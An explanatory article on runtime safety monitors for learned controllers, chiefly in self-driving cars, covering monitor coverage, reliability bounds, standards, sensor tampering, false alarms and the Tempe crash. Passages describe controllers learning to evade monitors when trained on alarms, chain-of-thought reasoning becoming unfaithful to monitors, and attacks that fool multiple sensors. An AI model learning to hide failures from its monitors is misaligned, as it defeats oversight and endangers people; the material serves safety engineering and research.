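Alarms come only from failures the monitor can detect, so training the controller on them can reduce the monitor's coverage. Suppose a controller produces 100 hazardous failures, of which the monitor averts 90 and misses 10. Training on the alarms then removes 80 of the 90 and none of the 10. The controller now fails 20 times instead of 100, but the monitor's coverage has fallen from 90% to 50%. There are still 10 accidents, but anyone who still assumed 90% coverage in the safety argument would predict two.

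The number of accidents can also rise. Suppose a lidar monitor often fails to detect black cars, and the controller's training rewards short journeys and penalizes alarms. The controller may learn to keep its distance from white cars, because following them too closely sets off the monitor, and to make up the lost time by following black cars more closely.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives general advice on this problem, though it is about general-purpose AI systems, not vehicles. Shah and colleagues point out that when a system stops misbehaving after training against an automated judge, either the bad behaviour has gone or the judge can no longer detect it. They therefore advise developers to check a system with different techniques from those used to train it. Ideally, monitoring should also be decorrelated from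 training, because its main purpose is to catch "exactly those failures which training failed to remove".

Shah and colleagues are less worried about developers who only look at alarm rates when choosing between saved versions of a system. They accept that this could favour a version that hides its bad behaviour better, but expect the effect to be minor. The driving experiment suggests some caution even here, because with twice the vehicles, the monitor averted the fewest crashes at stage 5. A car maker that chose the version needing the fewest successful interventions would therefore have chosen stage 5 over stage 2, which crashed less often.

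There is some evidence from language models that training against a monitor can weaken it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, studied monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Such a monitor is useful only if the written reasoning matches what the model does, and optimizing against the monitor can make the match worse. The researchers devised a further stage of training to improve the match. In three models with degraded reasoning, this restored most or all of the monitors' lost effectiveness. A car's controller writes no reasoning, so the result does not apply directly. Terrosi and colleagues list training on alarms as a question for future work, and no published driving experiment seems to have answered it.

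The neural Simplex architecture trains its controller on the monitor's interventions, apparently without this problem. A proof shows that the monitor stops every unrecoverable command, so as long as the proof's assumptions hold, the controller cannot learn a dangerous habit that the monitor misses. The risk of training on alarms depends on how much the monitor misses. If it misses some hazards, engineers can still use its alarms to find difficult scenes, provided that annotators label everything in each scene from all available sensors and engineers keep a separate set of hazards out of training for the next test.

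*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor whose alarms can stop a robot arm and also provide data for retraining. Because the monitor depends on both the controller and a learned safety boundary, the researchers retrained both together in one system. *Who Improves the Robot?* keeps an independent evaluator outside the entire improvement process and warns that raising an alarm threshold merely to reduce interventions can conceal declining safety.

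### Claiming that the monitor is perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to multiply two numbers without assuming that the channels fail independently. One channel is complex, and engineers claim only that it rarely fails. The other is so simple, and they have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail in any situation it has to handle. Instead of estimating how often the simple channel fails, they estimate the probability that it isn't perfect:

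P(both fail) ≤ P(controller fails) × P(monitor is not perfect)

Suppose the controller fails in 1 of every 10,000 hazardous situations, and engineers are 99% sure that the monitor is perfect. If it is perfect, the two never fail together. If it isn't, the worst possibility is that it fails every time the controller does, which is in 1 situation in 10,000. The overall probability is then at most:

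0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001

The product is one in a million, even allowing for the worst possible correlation. Multiplying is valid because whether the monitor has a flaw was settled when engineers built it and, unlike its failures, doesn't vary between situations. The result is cautious, since a flawed monitor would probably still work most of the time.

The 1% is the chance that the monitor contains any flaw that could ever cause a failure, not the share of situations in which it fails. If engineers built 100 different monitors with equal care and evidence, they would expect about one to have such a flaw. A monitor that works in 99% of tests is known to be flawed, so engineers can claim no credit for it under the formula.

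This approach also makes the argument about retraining valid for monitors that qualify. A perfect monitor handles every kind of failure, so a new mixture of failures can't lower its coverage. After each update, engineers would need to remeasure only the controller's failure rate.

A claim of perfection has another advantage for large fleets. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* notes that it can help assess the chance that a system never fails in its lifetime. A monitor that fails once in 10 million situations will fail about 100 times over a billion situations across a fleet. If engineers are 99% sure that a monitor is perfect, there is at least a 99% chance that it will never fail.

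The weak point is the figure of 99%. It has to come from judgement about the proof, the monitor's simplicity and its record in tests, and no experiment on a single monitor can measure it directly. The engineers' doubts about the two channels may also have a common source. Suppose they are 95% sure that they have understood road conditions correctly. In that case the controller fails in 1 situation in 10,000 and the monitor has a 1% chance of being flawed. If they have misunderstood, the figures are 1 in 1,000 and 50%. Multiplying the average of each figure gives about 5 failures per million, but the correct average is:

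0.95 × 0.0001 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.5 ≈ 26 per million

The argument must now account for dependence between the engineers' doubts instead of dependence between the channels' failures. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, specify that the original bound applies at the level of random failures, where both probabilities are treated as known.

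Some engineers may find perfection too strong a claim for any real program. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues consider a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. If engineers were 99% sure that the monitor fails at most once in 10 million situations, that failure rate would add at most 0.1 per million to the bound in the first example, raising it to 1.1 per million.

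### Whether a monitor with a physical sensor can qualify

The lidar monitor in *Perception Simplex* is certain to fail in some road conditions, such as dense fog, so it can't be perfect. Its simple rules and its proof seem to make it a natural candidate for a possibly perfect monitor, but its probability of imperfection is 1. The bound is therefore no better than the controller's own failure rate.

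Engineers can separate the monitor's logic from its sensor. The logic may be perfect on the condition that the sensor meets its stated assumptions, such as that every solid object within range returns a measurable signal. The bound then needs another term for situations where those assumptions fail:

P(both fail) ≤ P(controller fails) × P(logic is not perfect) + P(controller fails while the sensor's assumptions are false)

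With the earlier figures, the term for flawed logic is 1 per million. If 5% of the controller's failures happen in fog too dense for the lidar, the sensor term is 5 per million and the total is 6. More work on the proof could remove at most one sixth of the total. If retraining halves the controller's failures but removes none of those in fog, the total falls only to 5.5 per million. Coverage measured before the retraining would then be wrong for the same reason as in the driving experiment.

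The sensor term is also the hard one to measure, because it is a rate of joint failure and needs nearly as much testing as the whole car. Engineers could try to avoid this by keeping the car out of conditions in which the sensor fails, but the car would then need a detector for those conditions. The National Academies warn that such a detector may itself depend on learned perception and make errors. For example, if a camera network judges whether the fog is too thick for the lidar, the monitor assumed to be perfect depends on a learned component.

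A monitor on the open road therefore probably can't qualify as a whole, although its logic might. A monitor is more likely to qualify where engineers control the surroundings or measure something inside the machine. For example, a monitor on a robot arm can check the joint angles against fixed limits, and a vehicle inside a factory never has to operate in fog. Sensors can still break or drift out of calibration, but engineers have long experience of estimating such faults. These monitors prevent a narrower set of accidents, but a safety argument could claim much more for them within that set.

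### What the standards require

The main safety standards for cars and aircraft mostly require an argument for independence, not a measurement of it. ISO 26262, which covers faults in a car's electronics and software, grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Engineers may divide an ASIL D requirement between two parts, for example by assigning the full requirement to a monitor and leaving the controller under ordinary quality management. This division suits the Simplex design well.

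The division is valid only if the two parts are sufficiently independent. Engineers must check for common causes of failure and for cascading failures, in which a fault in one part spreads to the other. They look for shared power supplies, shared inputs, identical components and exposure to the same heat or vibration. But ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and a camera facing a low sun may be working as designed.

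ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from a system's limits when nothing has broken, a subject it calls the safety of the intended functionality. It requires engineers to look for triggering conditions, such as glare, that turn a limit into a hazard, and to assess the risk that remains in both known and unknown scenarios. Fog could be a triggering condition for a camera and a lidar at once, so a team that analyses each sensor alone might miss the most important case. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) singles out this class of risk as one where the complexity of automated driving makes safety assurance particularly uncertain.

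ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI in road vehicles, with guidance on training data, safety arguments and monitoring during operation. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, centers on the safety argument. According to the National Academies, it requires evidence and logical reasoning for every safety claim. A company that multiplies two failure rates would therefore have to justify treating the failures as independent.

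UL 4600 also uses safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the argument still holds once the product is in use. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) finds that the reason an indicator contributes to safety often remains implicit, and proposes further indicators to check the original ones. For example, if the number of interventions per 1,000 kilometres halves after an update, the controller may have become safer, or it may now be failing in ways that the monitor can't detect. A second indicator, such as the number of near misses without an alarm, would help distinguish these two cases.

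In aviation, ASTM F3269 sets out how runtime assurance can bound the behaviour of a complex function on an aircraft. Most of the safety evidence must concern the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, so the complex function needs less. Under 2024 machine learning guidance from the European regulator EASA, a conventional backup that takes over when monitoring finds a bad output can similarly compensate for some of the remaining uncertainty about a network. EASA proposed more formal specifications in November 2025. For spacecraft, a 2024 handbook from ECSS, the European body for space standards, includes guidance on a similar arrangement called a safety cage.

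None of these documents appears to set a maximum correlation between two perception channels or specify how much credit a monitor deserves after the controller changes. The older industrial standard IEC 61508 includes a method for scoring the beta factor, but that method applies to random hardware failures. Two teams could follow the same standard and reach very different figures for the same pair of networks.

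### What the National Academies concluded

In a 2025 review based on knowledge up to the end of 2024, the US National Academies compared an image classifier that was right 97.0% of the time with the error rate of one in a billion that is common in safety-critical systems. They concluded that existing machine-learning methods alone can't close the gap. The comparison is rough, because errors per image aren't the same measure as dangerous failures per hour. If the figures are taken literally, a monitor would need to catch 99.999997% of the classifier's errors to close the gap, and no experiment on monitors has come close to demonstrating that.

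The report suggests either external monitoring, by adding radar or lidar for cases where cameras fail, or internal monitoring, by developing networks that can reliably estimate their own uncertainty. It also recommends a novelty detector for each learned component, but finds that the accuracy of these detectors depends on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment. One reason is that networks tend to learn only the features their training task requires. If an unfamiliar vehicle differs from familiar ones only in a feature that never varied in the training images, the detector may treat it as ordinary.

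Some committee members were more direct when they presented the report. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich said that designs must include redundancy and guardrails that detect a likely mistake and switch to a more reliable backup (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). George Pappas, who chaired the committee, called such safeguards the most immediate challenge.

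Research on coincident failures seems to weaken the National Academies' suggestion that several teams write a system's requirements independently and treat good agreement as an important sign that the requirements are valid. Separate teams are likely to catch some of each other's omissions. But Knight and Leveson's programmers also worked separately and made some of the same mistakes, so teams may agree only because they all forgot the same hazard.

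The report also calls for an "outer loop", in which engineers detect situations that are new to the system, collect data on them and retrain it. Dietterich added that engineers must then revalidate the whole system. For the car at the start of this section, revalidation on the road would take 300 million failure-free kilometres after every update. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove 100,000 kilometres a year would need three years to cover that distance. Engineers who want to update a controller every few months must therefore get most of their evidence from simulation and staged hazards, which can include only the kinds of failure that somebody has thought to test.

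## Can a monitor be trusted when someone tampers with the sensors?

Low measured failure rates give little assurance against an attacker, who can look for the failures that staged tests leave out. A monitor that follows the majority of three sensor channels misses only about 3 hazards per million if each channel misses 1 in 1,000 and the channels fail independently. But someone who can alter two of the channels can make both report an empty lane whenever they choose, however rarely the two would fail together by chance.

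Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, point out that the errors an attacker introduces need not stay below a known size or follow a known probability distribution, although the usual methods for imperfect measurements assume they do. They therefore limit only the number of sensors the attacker controls, and allow those sensors to report anything. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, do the same, and cite earlier work that falsified the speed readings of a car's anti-lock brakes in a way that could make the driver lose control.

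### How many sensors it takes

Suppose every sensor measures the same distance, and the ones nobody has tampered with are exact. If one of two sensors shows 20 metres and the other 60, the monitor can detect that at least one reading is wrong, but it can't determine which. If a third also shows 20 metres, and the attacker controls at most one sensor, the distance must be 20 metres.

In general, a monitor needs at least 2q + 1 sensors to correct q false readings. With only 2q, an attacker can make q sensors agree on a false value while the other q show the true one, and the monitor cannot tell which half is correct. With one more sensor, the correct readings are always in the majority. A monitor can correct one false reading with three sensors and two with five.

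The same limit applies when channels vote on whether to brake. If a car has p channels and brakes when at least k of them report an obstacle, an attacker must corrupt p − k + 1 channels to hide a real obstacle and k channels to cause needless braking.

| Rule for braking | Channels to corrupt to hide an obstacle | Channels to corrupt to cause needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1 | 1 |
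| Either of two | 2 | 1 |
| Both of two | 1 | 2 |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 |
| Any of three | 3 | 1 |

The two numbers add to p + 1, so with a fixed number of channels, any rule that makes one attack harder makes the other easier. For the monitor to withstand either attack when q channels are corrupted, both numbers must be at least q + 1, which again requires 2q + 1 channels.

The rule is based on the number of corrupted channels, but one action may corrupt several. If three cameras feed copies of the same network, a single misleading object in the road could fool all three. Similarly, one rinse with water disabled two sensors in the Perpignan accident.

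### Recovering the state of a moving machine

A monitor usually needs several quantities, such as distance and speed, and its sensors measure different ones. Fawzi and colleagues extended the rule to this case, using a simple model of a machine:

x(t + 1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

Here x is the state, A describes how the state changes from one step to the next, y is the list of sensor readings, and C describes what each sensor measures. The attacker adds e, which is zero for every sensor the attacker does not control. A monitor can recover the state despite q corrupted sensors exactly when any two different states would eventually produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. Known commands to the machine do not change this result.

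The reason is the same as for a single quantity. If two states produce different readings on only 2q sensors, the attacker can change q of them to match the wrong state. The monitor then receives the same readings it would get if the wrong state were the true one and the attacker had changed the other q. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) relates the condition to coding theory, where a code can correct q errors only if any two valid messages differ in more than 2q places. Shoukry and Tabuada require that the state can still be worked out after any 2q sensors are removed, a condition they call 2q-sparse observability.

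Suppose a car approaches a stopped lorry at a steady speed, with two sensors for distance and three for closing speed. Five sensors that all measured the same quantity could correct two false readings, but these five cannot reliably correct even one. If one distance sensor shows 40 metres, the other shows 50, and both readings fall at the right rate, the speed readings fit either distance. Replacing one speed sensor with a third distance sensor would let the monitor correct one false reading. It doesn't need the third speed sensor, because the change in each distance reading over time also gives the speed.

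No method can always recover the state once the attacker controls half of the sensors. Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost every combination of A and C allows recovery when the attacker controls fewer than half. The car with two distance sensors is an exception, and such exceptions are common in real machines, where many sensors give no information about some of the quantities in the state.

The best method for recovering the state looks for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that would explain the readings, much as Antonante and colleagues' monitor looks for the smallest set of faults. With many sensors, this search can take too long to compute in practice. Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster method that may correct fewer errors. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the condition to nonlinear systems, which include most vehicles.

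### When the monitor needs only part of the state

A monitor often doesn't need to know the full state. If the car's safety rule is only a speed limit, the monitor can use all five original sensors, because it can calculate speed from how fast the distance sensors' readings change. It can then withstand two corrupted sensors instead of none. It still cannot determine the distance, but the rule doesn't depend on it.

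Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, used this idea to keep a machine safe when the attacker controls too many sensors for anyone to recover its state. Their controller considers every state that fits the readings and looks for a command that is safe in all of them. If the lorry could be 40 or 50 metres away, the car brakes as if it were 40. Sometimes no such command exists. If a pedestrian could be on the left or on the right, steering either way might hit her, so the car has no safe command unless braking is safe in both cases.

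The list of possible states can be long. If two of five sensors may be false, and any three are enough to determine the state, there are at most ten possibilities, one for each choice of three honest sensors. If five of 20 may be false, there can be 15,504. A follow-up, *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025), derives a bound that avoids much of this computation.

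Al-Eryani applies the same reasoning to a Simplex monitor, which only has to decide whether to hand control to the fallback. If readings are noise-free, a monitor that hands over control only after the machine crosses a set trigger level can guarantee safety against q corrupted channels if and only if it could still compute the quantities in the safety rule after losing any 2q channels. Tan and colleagues had already used essentially the same condition to guarantee safe control. Al-Eryani's main addition is the proof that the condition is necessary for this kind of monitor.

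His test case was a simulated mobile phone network of six cells in a ring, where a learned controller moves traffic between neighbouring cells. The monitor had eight measurement channels, six derived from handsets and two from counters inside the base stations. It could withstand one corrupted channel if the safety rule forbade an overload in any cell, and still only one if the rule covered three cells. It could withstand two if the rule covered a single cell or two cells on opposite sides of the ring, and three if the rule covered only the total traffic. A network operator gets these gains by protecting less, since a rule about total traffic permits an overload in a single cell.

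### Safety or availability

Al-Eryani then corrupted two channels of the network that could withstand only one. He chose a combination of loads that affected only four of the eight channels, and changed two of those four. The readings then had two possible explanations: either the network was heading for an overload and these two channels were false, or it was fine and the other two were false. In the simulation, the attacker could also influence the learned controller, and used it to push the network towards the overload. Three types of monitor gave these results:

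| What the monitor did | Control passed to the fallback | Largest deviation in load (1 = overload) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the explanation the attacker wanted | Never | 52.9 |
| Assumed the worst explanation that fitted | Step 13 | 0.58 |
| Handed over once the explanations disagreed | Step 5 | 0.23 |

The model has no upper limit on load, so the 52.9 is unrealistic. A more ordinary monitor, which computed a best fit to all the readings, also handed over in time, at step 14, so the attack does not defeat every monitor in common use.

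Any monitor restricted to those channels would receive the same readings from a safe network and an unsafe one, so it must either leave the learned controller in charge and risk losing safety, or hand over and risk interrupting a network that was working well. A monitor that always assumes the worst explanation for its readings preserves safety, as long as the attacker controls no more channels than the designers allowed for and the fallback works. But the attacker can then force the fallback at will. An attacker could stop a car this way, but not make it crash. The fallback must also work without the corrupted readings, so hard braking would qualify but steering to the side of the road would not.

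Noise gives the attacker some room even when the monitor has enough channels. Al-Eryani derives a limit on how far apart two explanations of the same readings can be:

largest difference = 2 × noise / margin

The margin measures how strongly a change in the safety-relevant quantity shows up in the readings after the monitor loses the 2q channels that matter most. In one example, the margin is 0.913, the learned controller may run at deviations up to 0.20, and the monitor hands over control at 0.30. With noise of 0.03, possible explanations of the readings differ by at most 0.066, which is less than the 0.10 gap between those two limits. With noise of 0.1, they can differ by 0.22, so an attacker could make the monitor interrupt the controller during normal operation.

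### What a few trusted sensors are worth

The largest gain in Al-Eryani's results comes from assuming that the attacker can corrupt handset measurements but not the counters inside the base stations. With three counters, the monitor can withstand two corrupted channels if the attacker can corrupt any channel, and six if the attacker can corrupt only handset channels.

The limit of six corrupted channels covers every handset channel in the network. Traffic spreads between neighbouring cells, so the monitor can work out the load in all six cells by observing three counters over time, without using the handsets. Two counters are not enough for this, and with two the limit stays at one corrupted channel whether or not the counters are assumed to be trustworthy. With three, the limit rises from two to six only if the counters can be trusted.

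A car has no obvious equivalent. Its wheel-speed sensors are fairly hard to influence from the roadside, but they can't detect obstacles. Cameras, lidar and radar detect obstacles but rely on signals from outside the car, which an attacker may be able to change.

A monitor that only compares the reports of several AI agents has no trusted channel, so it can expose a faulty agent but not false information that all the agents share. Al-Eryani simulated five agents that each drew the correct conclusion from corrupted measurements. The network went far past the point of overload, yet the agents' reports agreed and no agent's trust score fell below 0.48, on a scale where 1 is full trust. When one agent was itself at fault, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02.

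These results come from a single-author preprint from a company, NeuroBazar, and were obtained on a simplified model of a network. The attack also requires accurate knowledge of the system. When Al-Eryani added random errors of 0.5% to the attacker's model of the system, the false readings became detectable in 76% of trials. With errors of 1%, they became detectable in 92%.

Errors in the defender's model can be dangerous too. When Al-Eryani estimated the model from 400 samples of the network's own data, the standard test overstated how many corrupted channels the monitor could withstand, giving three instead of one. The car example suggests that this can happen when an estimated model contains a tiny false link between distance and speed. The test then counts the speed sensors as evidence about distance, even though any real effect would be too small to distinguish from noise. Al-Eryani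 recommends counting only evidence above a stated minimum margin. He also notes that the theory assumes the attacker keeps to the same channels, and that an attacker who switches channels can defeat some designs that would otherwise work.

### Genuine readings of a staged situation

Encryption and digital signatures can establish that a reading came from the right sensor and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the situation arose naturally. In Al-Eryani's example, a handset accurately reports a poor connection that its owner has caused on purpose. The report passes every security check, even though the attacker has chosen what the controller will respond to.

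He simulated this by having the attacker's devices generate real extra traffic in one cell. The monitor received correct readings and handed control to the fallback when it should have. The fallback kept the network safe with two extra sessions per period but not with five, because it couldn't shed traffic fast enough. Engineers can measure and improve the fallback's capacity in ordinary ways.

The closest case on the road is a person who steps in front of a robotaxi and stays there. The sensors record the scene correctly and the car is right to stop, but the person now controls when it moves. A more dangerous case is a real object that the car's sensors record correctly but its software misinterprets.

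### Objects that several channels miss

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) reported physical objects that driving software failed to detect even though it combined camera and lidar data. If a system used two-out-of-three voting among camera, lidar and radar, one such object could corrupt the first two and outvote the radar. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, describes later work by Zhu and colleagues with objects that interfere with all three sensors at once, and if all three miss an object, no voting rule can detect it.

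A simple monitor might withstand tampering better than a learned one. An object designed to confuse a neural network could still set off the lidar monitor of Bansal and colleagues, which detects changes of slope. This would need testing, and an attacker could also try to violate the assumptions behind the monitor's proof.

Fooling the detection software does not necessarily cause an accident. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), another survey, traced the effects of attacks from 121 papers through the rest of the vehicle's software. An error usually causes harm only if it lasts for many frames, remains after the car combines data from its other sensors, and involves something close enough to change the car's plans. Creating a false object within five metres is still difficult with modern lidars, some of which check the timing of their pulses or encode them. But later software can also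 make an error worse. For example, a false vehicle at medium range may lead the car to predict a collision and brake hard.

The two surveys differ on whether combining sensors helps. Zhang and colleagues mostly treat it as an obstacle for the attacker, while Khan and colleagues stress that attackers can target the rules for combining sensors. Both can be right. If the software gives most weight to lidar, attacking the camera may achieve little, but attacking the lidar may succeed even when the camera is working.

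There is little evidence to settle the question. Khan and colleagues found that few studies attacked combined sensors and that real-world tests were limited, and they tested their own combined attack only in simulation. They also found no defences that took account of consistency between sensors, but that seems too strong a claim about the whole field, because *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026) cites earlier consistency checks that can reveal attacks as well as faults. The paper tested five methods of combining camera and radar against eight camera attacks and three radar attacks, and describes itself as the first systematic study of its kind.

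The paper recommends including attacks in the training data as one defence. This should help against similar attacks but isn't guaranteed to work against new ones. Consistency checks don't need examples of the attack, but they work only when the attack leaves at least one channel unaffected.

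## False alarms, late alarms and what happens after an alarm

Even if nobody tampers with its sensors, most of a monitor's alarms will probably be false, because dangerous failures are rare. Suppose 1 in every 100,000 judgements concerns a dangerous failure, and the monitor detects 99% of these failures and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of safe situations. Over 10 million judgements, it would detect 99 of the 100 failures but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 100 would be genuine. To make half of the alarms genuine, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 1 in 100,000, the same as the failure rate.

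Braking in response to a monitor's alarms can be worthwhile even if most of them are false. If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as braking hard unnecessarily, the car should brake whenever the chance of a pedestrian is above about 0.1%, and in this example the chance after an alarm is 1%. But passengers would experience about 100 needless stops for each useful one, and the engineers would be under pressure to make the monitor less sensitive.

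A common way to reduce false alarms is to act only after several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur once in a billion judgements instead of once in a thousand. In practice, a drain cover that causes one false alarm will often cause the next two as well, so the improvement is much smaller. The rule also delays the response to every genuine alarm. At ten judgements a second, the third alarm comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres in that time.

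A low false-alarm rate per judgement can also make a false alarm likely over a whole journey. At 0.1% per judgement, again assuming independence, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 judgements is 63%, and a monitor making ten judgements a second reaches 1,000 in less than two minutes. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) therefore limits the probability of any false alarm across all the monitor's checks. Its monitor tests a mathematical safety certificate, a function whose expected value should keep falling while the system behaves as designed. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would also satisfy it. The paper evaluates the monitor's accuracy only by experiment.

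### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, gave exact definitions for their three measures of a monitor's benefits and costs. Each is an average over the situations the system will meet, with likely situations counting for more:

- Safety gain is the system's safety with the monitor minus its safety without it.
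- Residual hazard is the safety the system would have with perfect perception minus its safety with the monitor.
- Availability cost is how much less of its mission the system completes because of the monitor.

Suppose a network misses a hazard in 50 of 1,000 situations. The monitor stops the car in time in 40 of those 50, and stops it needlessly in 95 of the other 950. If each accident counts as 1 and each needless stop counts as one unit of lost availability, the safety gain is 40/1,000 = 0.04, the residual hazard is 10/1,000 = 0.01 and the availability cost is 95/1,000 = 0.095. The safety gain and the residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the network alone, which is 0.05 here.

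If a tenth of the needless stops caused a rear-end collision as bad as the accidents the monitor prevents, the safety gain would fall to 0.0305 and the residual hazard would rise to 0.0195. If more than 42% of them did, the safety gain would be negative, meaning the car would be safer without the monitor. Counting only detected and missed errors would not reveal this.

The results depend on how engineers score each outcome. Guerin and colleagues point out that most evaluations of image classifiers assume, usually implicitly, that every error is equally dangerous, although missing a pedestrian in the road is more dangerous than missing one on the pavement.

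### How late an alarm can be

An alarm has to come early enough for the fallback to work. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) expresses this as the number of consecutive monitoring cycles that can go wrong. It sorts a vehicle's situations into levels such as "safer", "safe" and "unsafe" by how close the vehicle is to breaking a safe-distance rule. Before the vehicle breaks the rule, the monitor can misjudge the risk for two cycles in a "safer" situation, one in a "safe" situation and none in an "unsafe" one.

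If the monitor checks too rarely, the risk can rise by a level or more between checks, and the fallback may start too late. But more frequent checks leave less time to compute each one. The interval must also suit every speed and acceleration the vehicle is designed for. For example, a car at 130 km/h covers 3.6 metres in a tenth of a second.

According to Al-Eryani, *A neuromorphic safety monitor for verifiable runtime assurance in stochastic control loops* (2026), by Sylvester Kaczmarek of Imperial College London, treats the monitor as an imperfect sensor and uses its measured miss rate, false-alarm rate and distribution of delays to derive an upper limit on the risk of failure over a fixed period. Al-Eryani considers this the strongest existing guarantee for a monitor with random errors.

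A much simpler sum shows why all three rates matter:

accidents = hazards × (share missed + share detected too late) + false alarms × chance that a false alarm causes an accident

Al-Eryani points out that tuning a monitor for fewer false alarms uses up part of the time available for responding. Suppose a car meets 100 hazards in a million kilometres. Its monitor misses 2% and detects another 3% too late, so 5 hazards end in accidents. It also raises 720 false alarms, and 1 in 500 of these leads to a collision, which brings the total to 6.4 accidents. Engineers then make the monitor wait for confirmation before raising an alarm. False alarms fall by 90% to 72, but the share of hazards detected too late rises from 3% to 8%. The total rises to 10.1 accidents, although passengers will probably think the car has improved.

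*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) considers a monitor that sometimes approves an unsafe action. It sets a maximum probability, α, for such a mistake at each time step, and adds a probability, η, that the design-stage safety proof does not hold. The risk over T steps is then at most η + α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T. An hour at ten judgements a second has 36,000 steps, so if engineers allow the monitor's mistakes a total risk of 1 in 1,000 for the hour, each step can have a risk of only about 1 in 36 million.

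Engineers have to get these probabilities from somewhere, and usually that means recorded failures. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) gives a limit for how often a monitor paired with a fallback misses a perception failure:

P(miss) ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV

Here δ is the miss rate the engineers aim for, and n is the number of recorded failures they use to set the alarm threshold. TV measures how much the failures on the road differ from the recorded ones, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. With δ = 5% and 99 recorded failures, the limit is 6% if TV is 0 and 26% if TV is 0.2. More recordings of the same kind shrink only the middle term, and nobody can measure TV for conditions the car has not yet met.

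### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat. The crash happened just before 10 p.m., and the NTSB notes that the road was dry and had street lighting.

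The car's sensors worked. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, according to the NTSB finding quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. At 40 mph (64 km/h), roughly the car's speed, it would travel about 100 metres in that time, and the braking calculation in the verified-monitor section gives a stopping distance of 32 metres. But the system never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that it treated her as a new object each time its classification changed, so it could not use her earlier positions to work out that she was crossing.

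*Blind Spot*, a newsletter article, describes the last moments before an Uber self-driving car crashed. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to swerve around what it had classified as a stationary obstacle. It then identified a bicycle moving into the car's path and abandoned the plan. The car could still have braked hard, but Uber's engineers had added a feature called action suppression to avoid unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, and the car only began to slow gradually. At 1.2 seconds before impact it was still doing 40 mph, and the operator got an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

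Hard braking at that point would have made the collision less severe, but would not have prevented it. With the same assumptions as before (a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 m/s²), a car that started to respond 1.2 seconds before impact would have hit her at about 40 km/h instead of 64.

The Volvo also had a separate monitor, its factory-fitted City Safety system, which had its own radar and could brake automatically in an emergency. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, City Safety was on whenever a person drove and off whenever Uber's system did. The same arrangement turned off Volvo's function for checking whether the driver was alert. IEEE Spectrum reported that Uber disabled City Safety because its radar might have interfered with Uber's sensors. Interference is a real engineering problem, but Uber did not fully replace what it had switched off, and the NTSB concluded that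 this removed a layer of redundancy.

Uber relied on the operator instead. According to the preliminary report, as quoted by KQED, emergency braking was off under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", and the system was not designed to alert the operator when braking was needed. The operator had been looking down towards her phone. She started to steer less than a second before impact and braked only afterwards.

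Fortune (2019) reports that Uber later told the NTSB its revised software would have correctly identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is weak evidence that the new system was safe, because the engineers already knew which failure they had to fix, but it suggests that the sensor data were good enough to avoid the crash.

### Tesla's needless braking

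Uber accepted the risk of late braking to get rid of false alarms. Tesla has had trouble with both false alarms and late reactions. NHTSA opened an inquiry in 2022 into Tesla cars that braked for no visible reason, and closed it in July 2026 after reported incidents fell to a handful. The agency's investigation into Tesla cars that may have reacted too little or too late in low visibility was still open.

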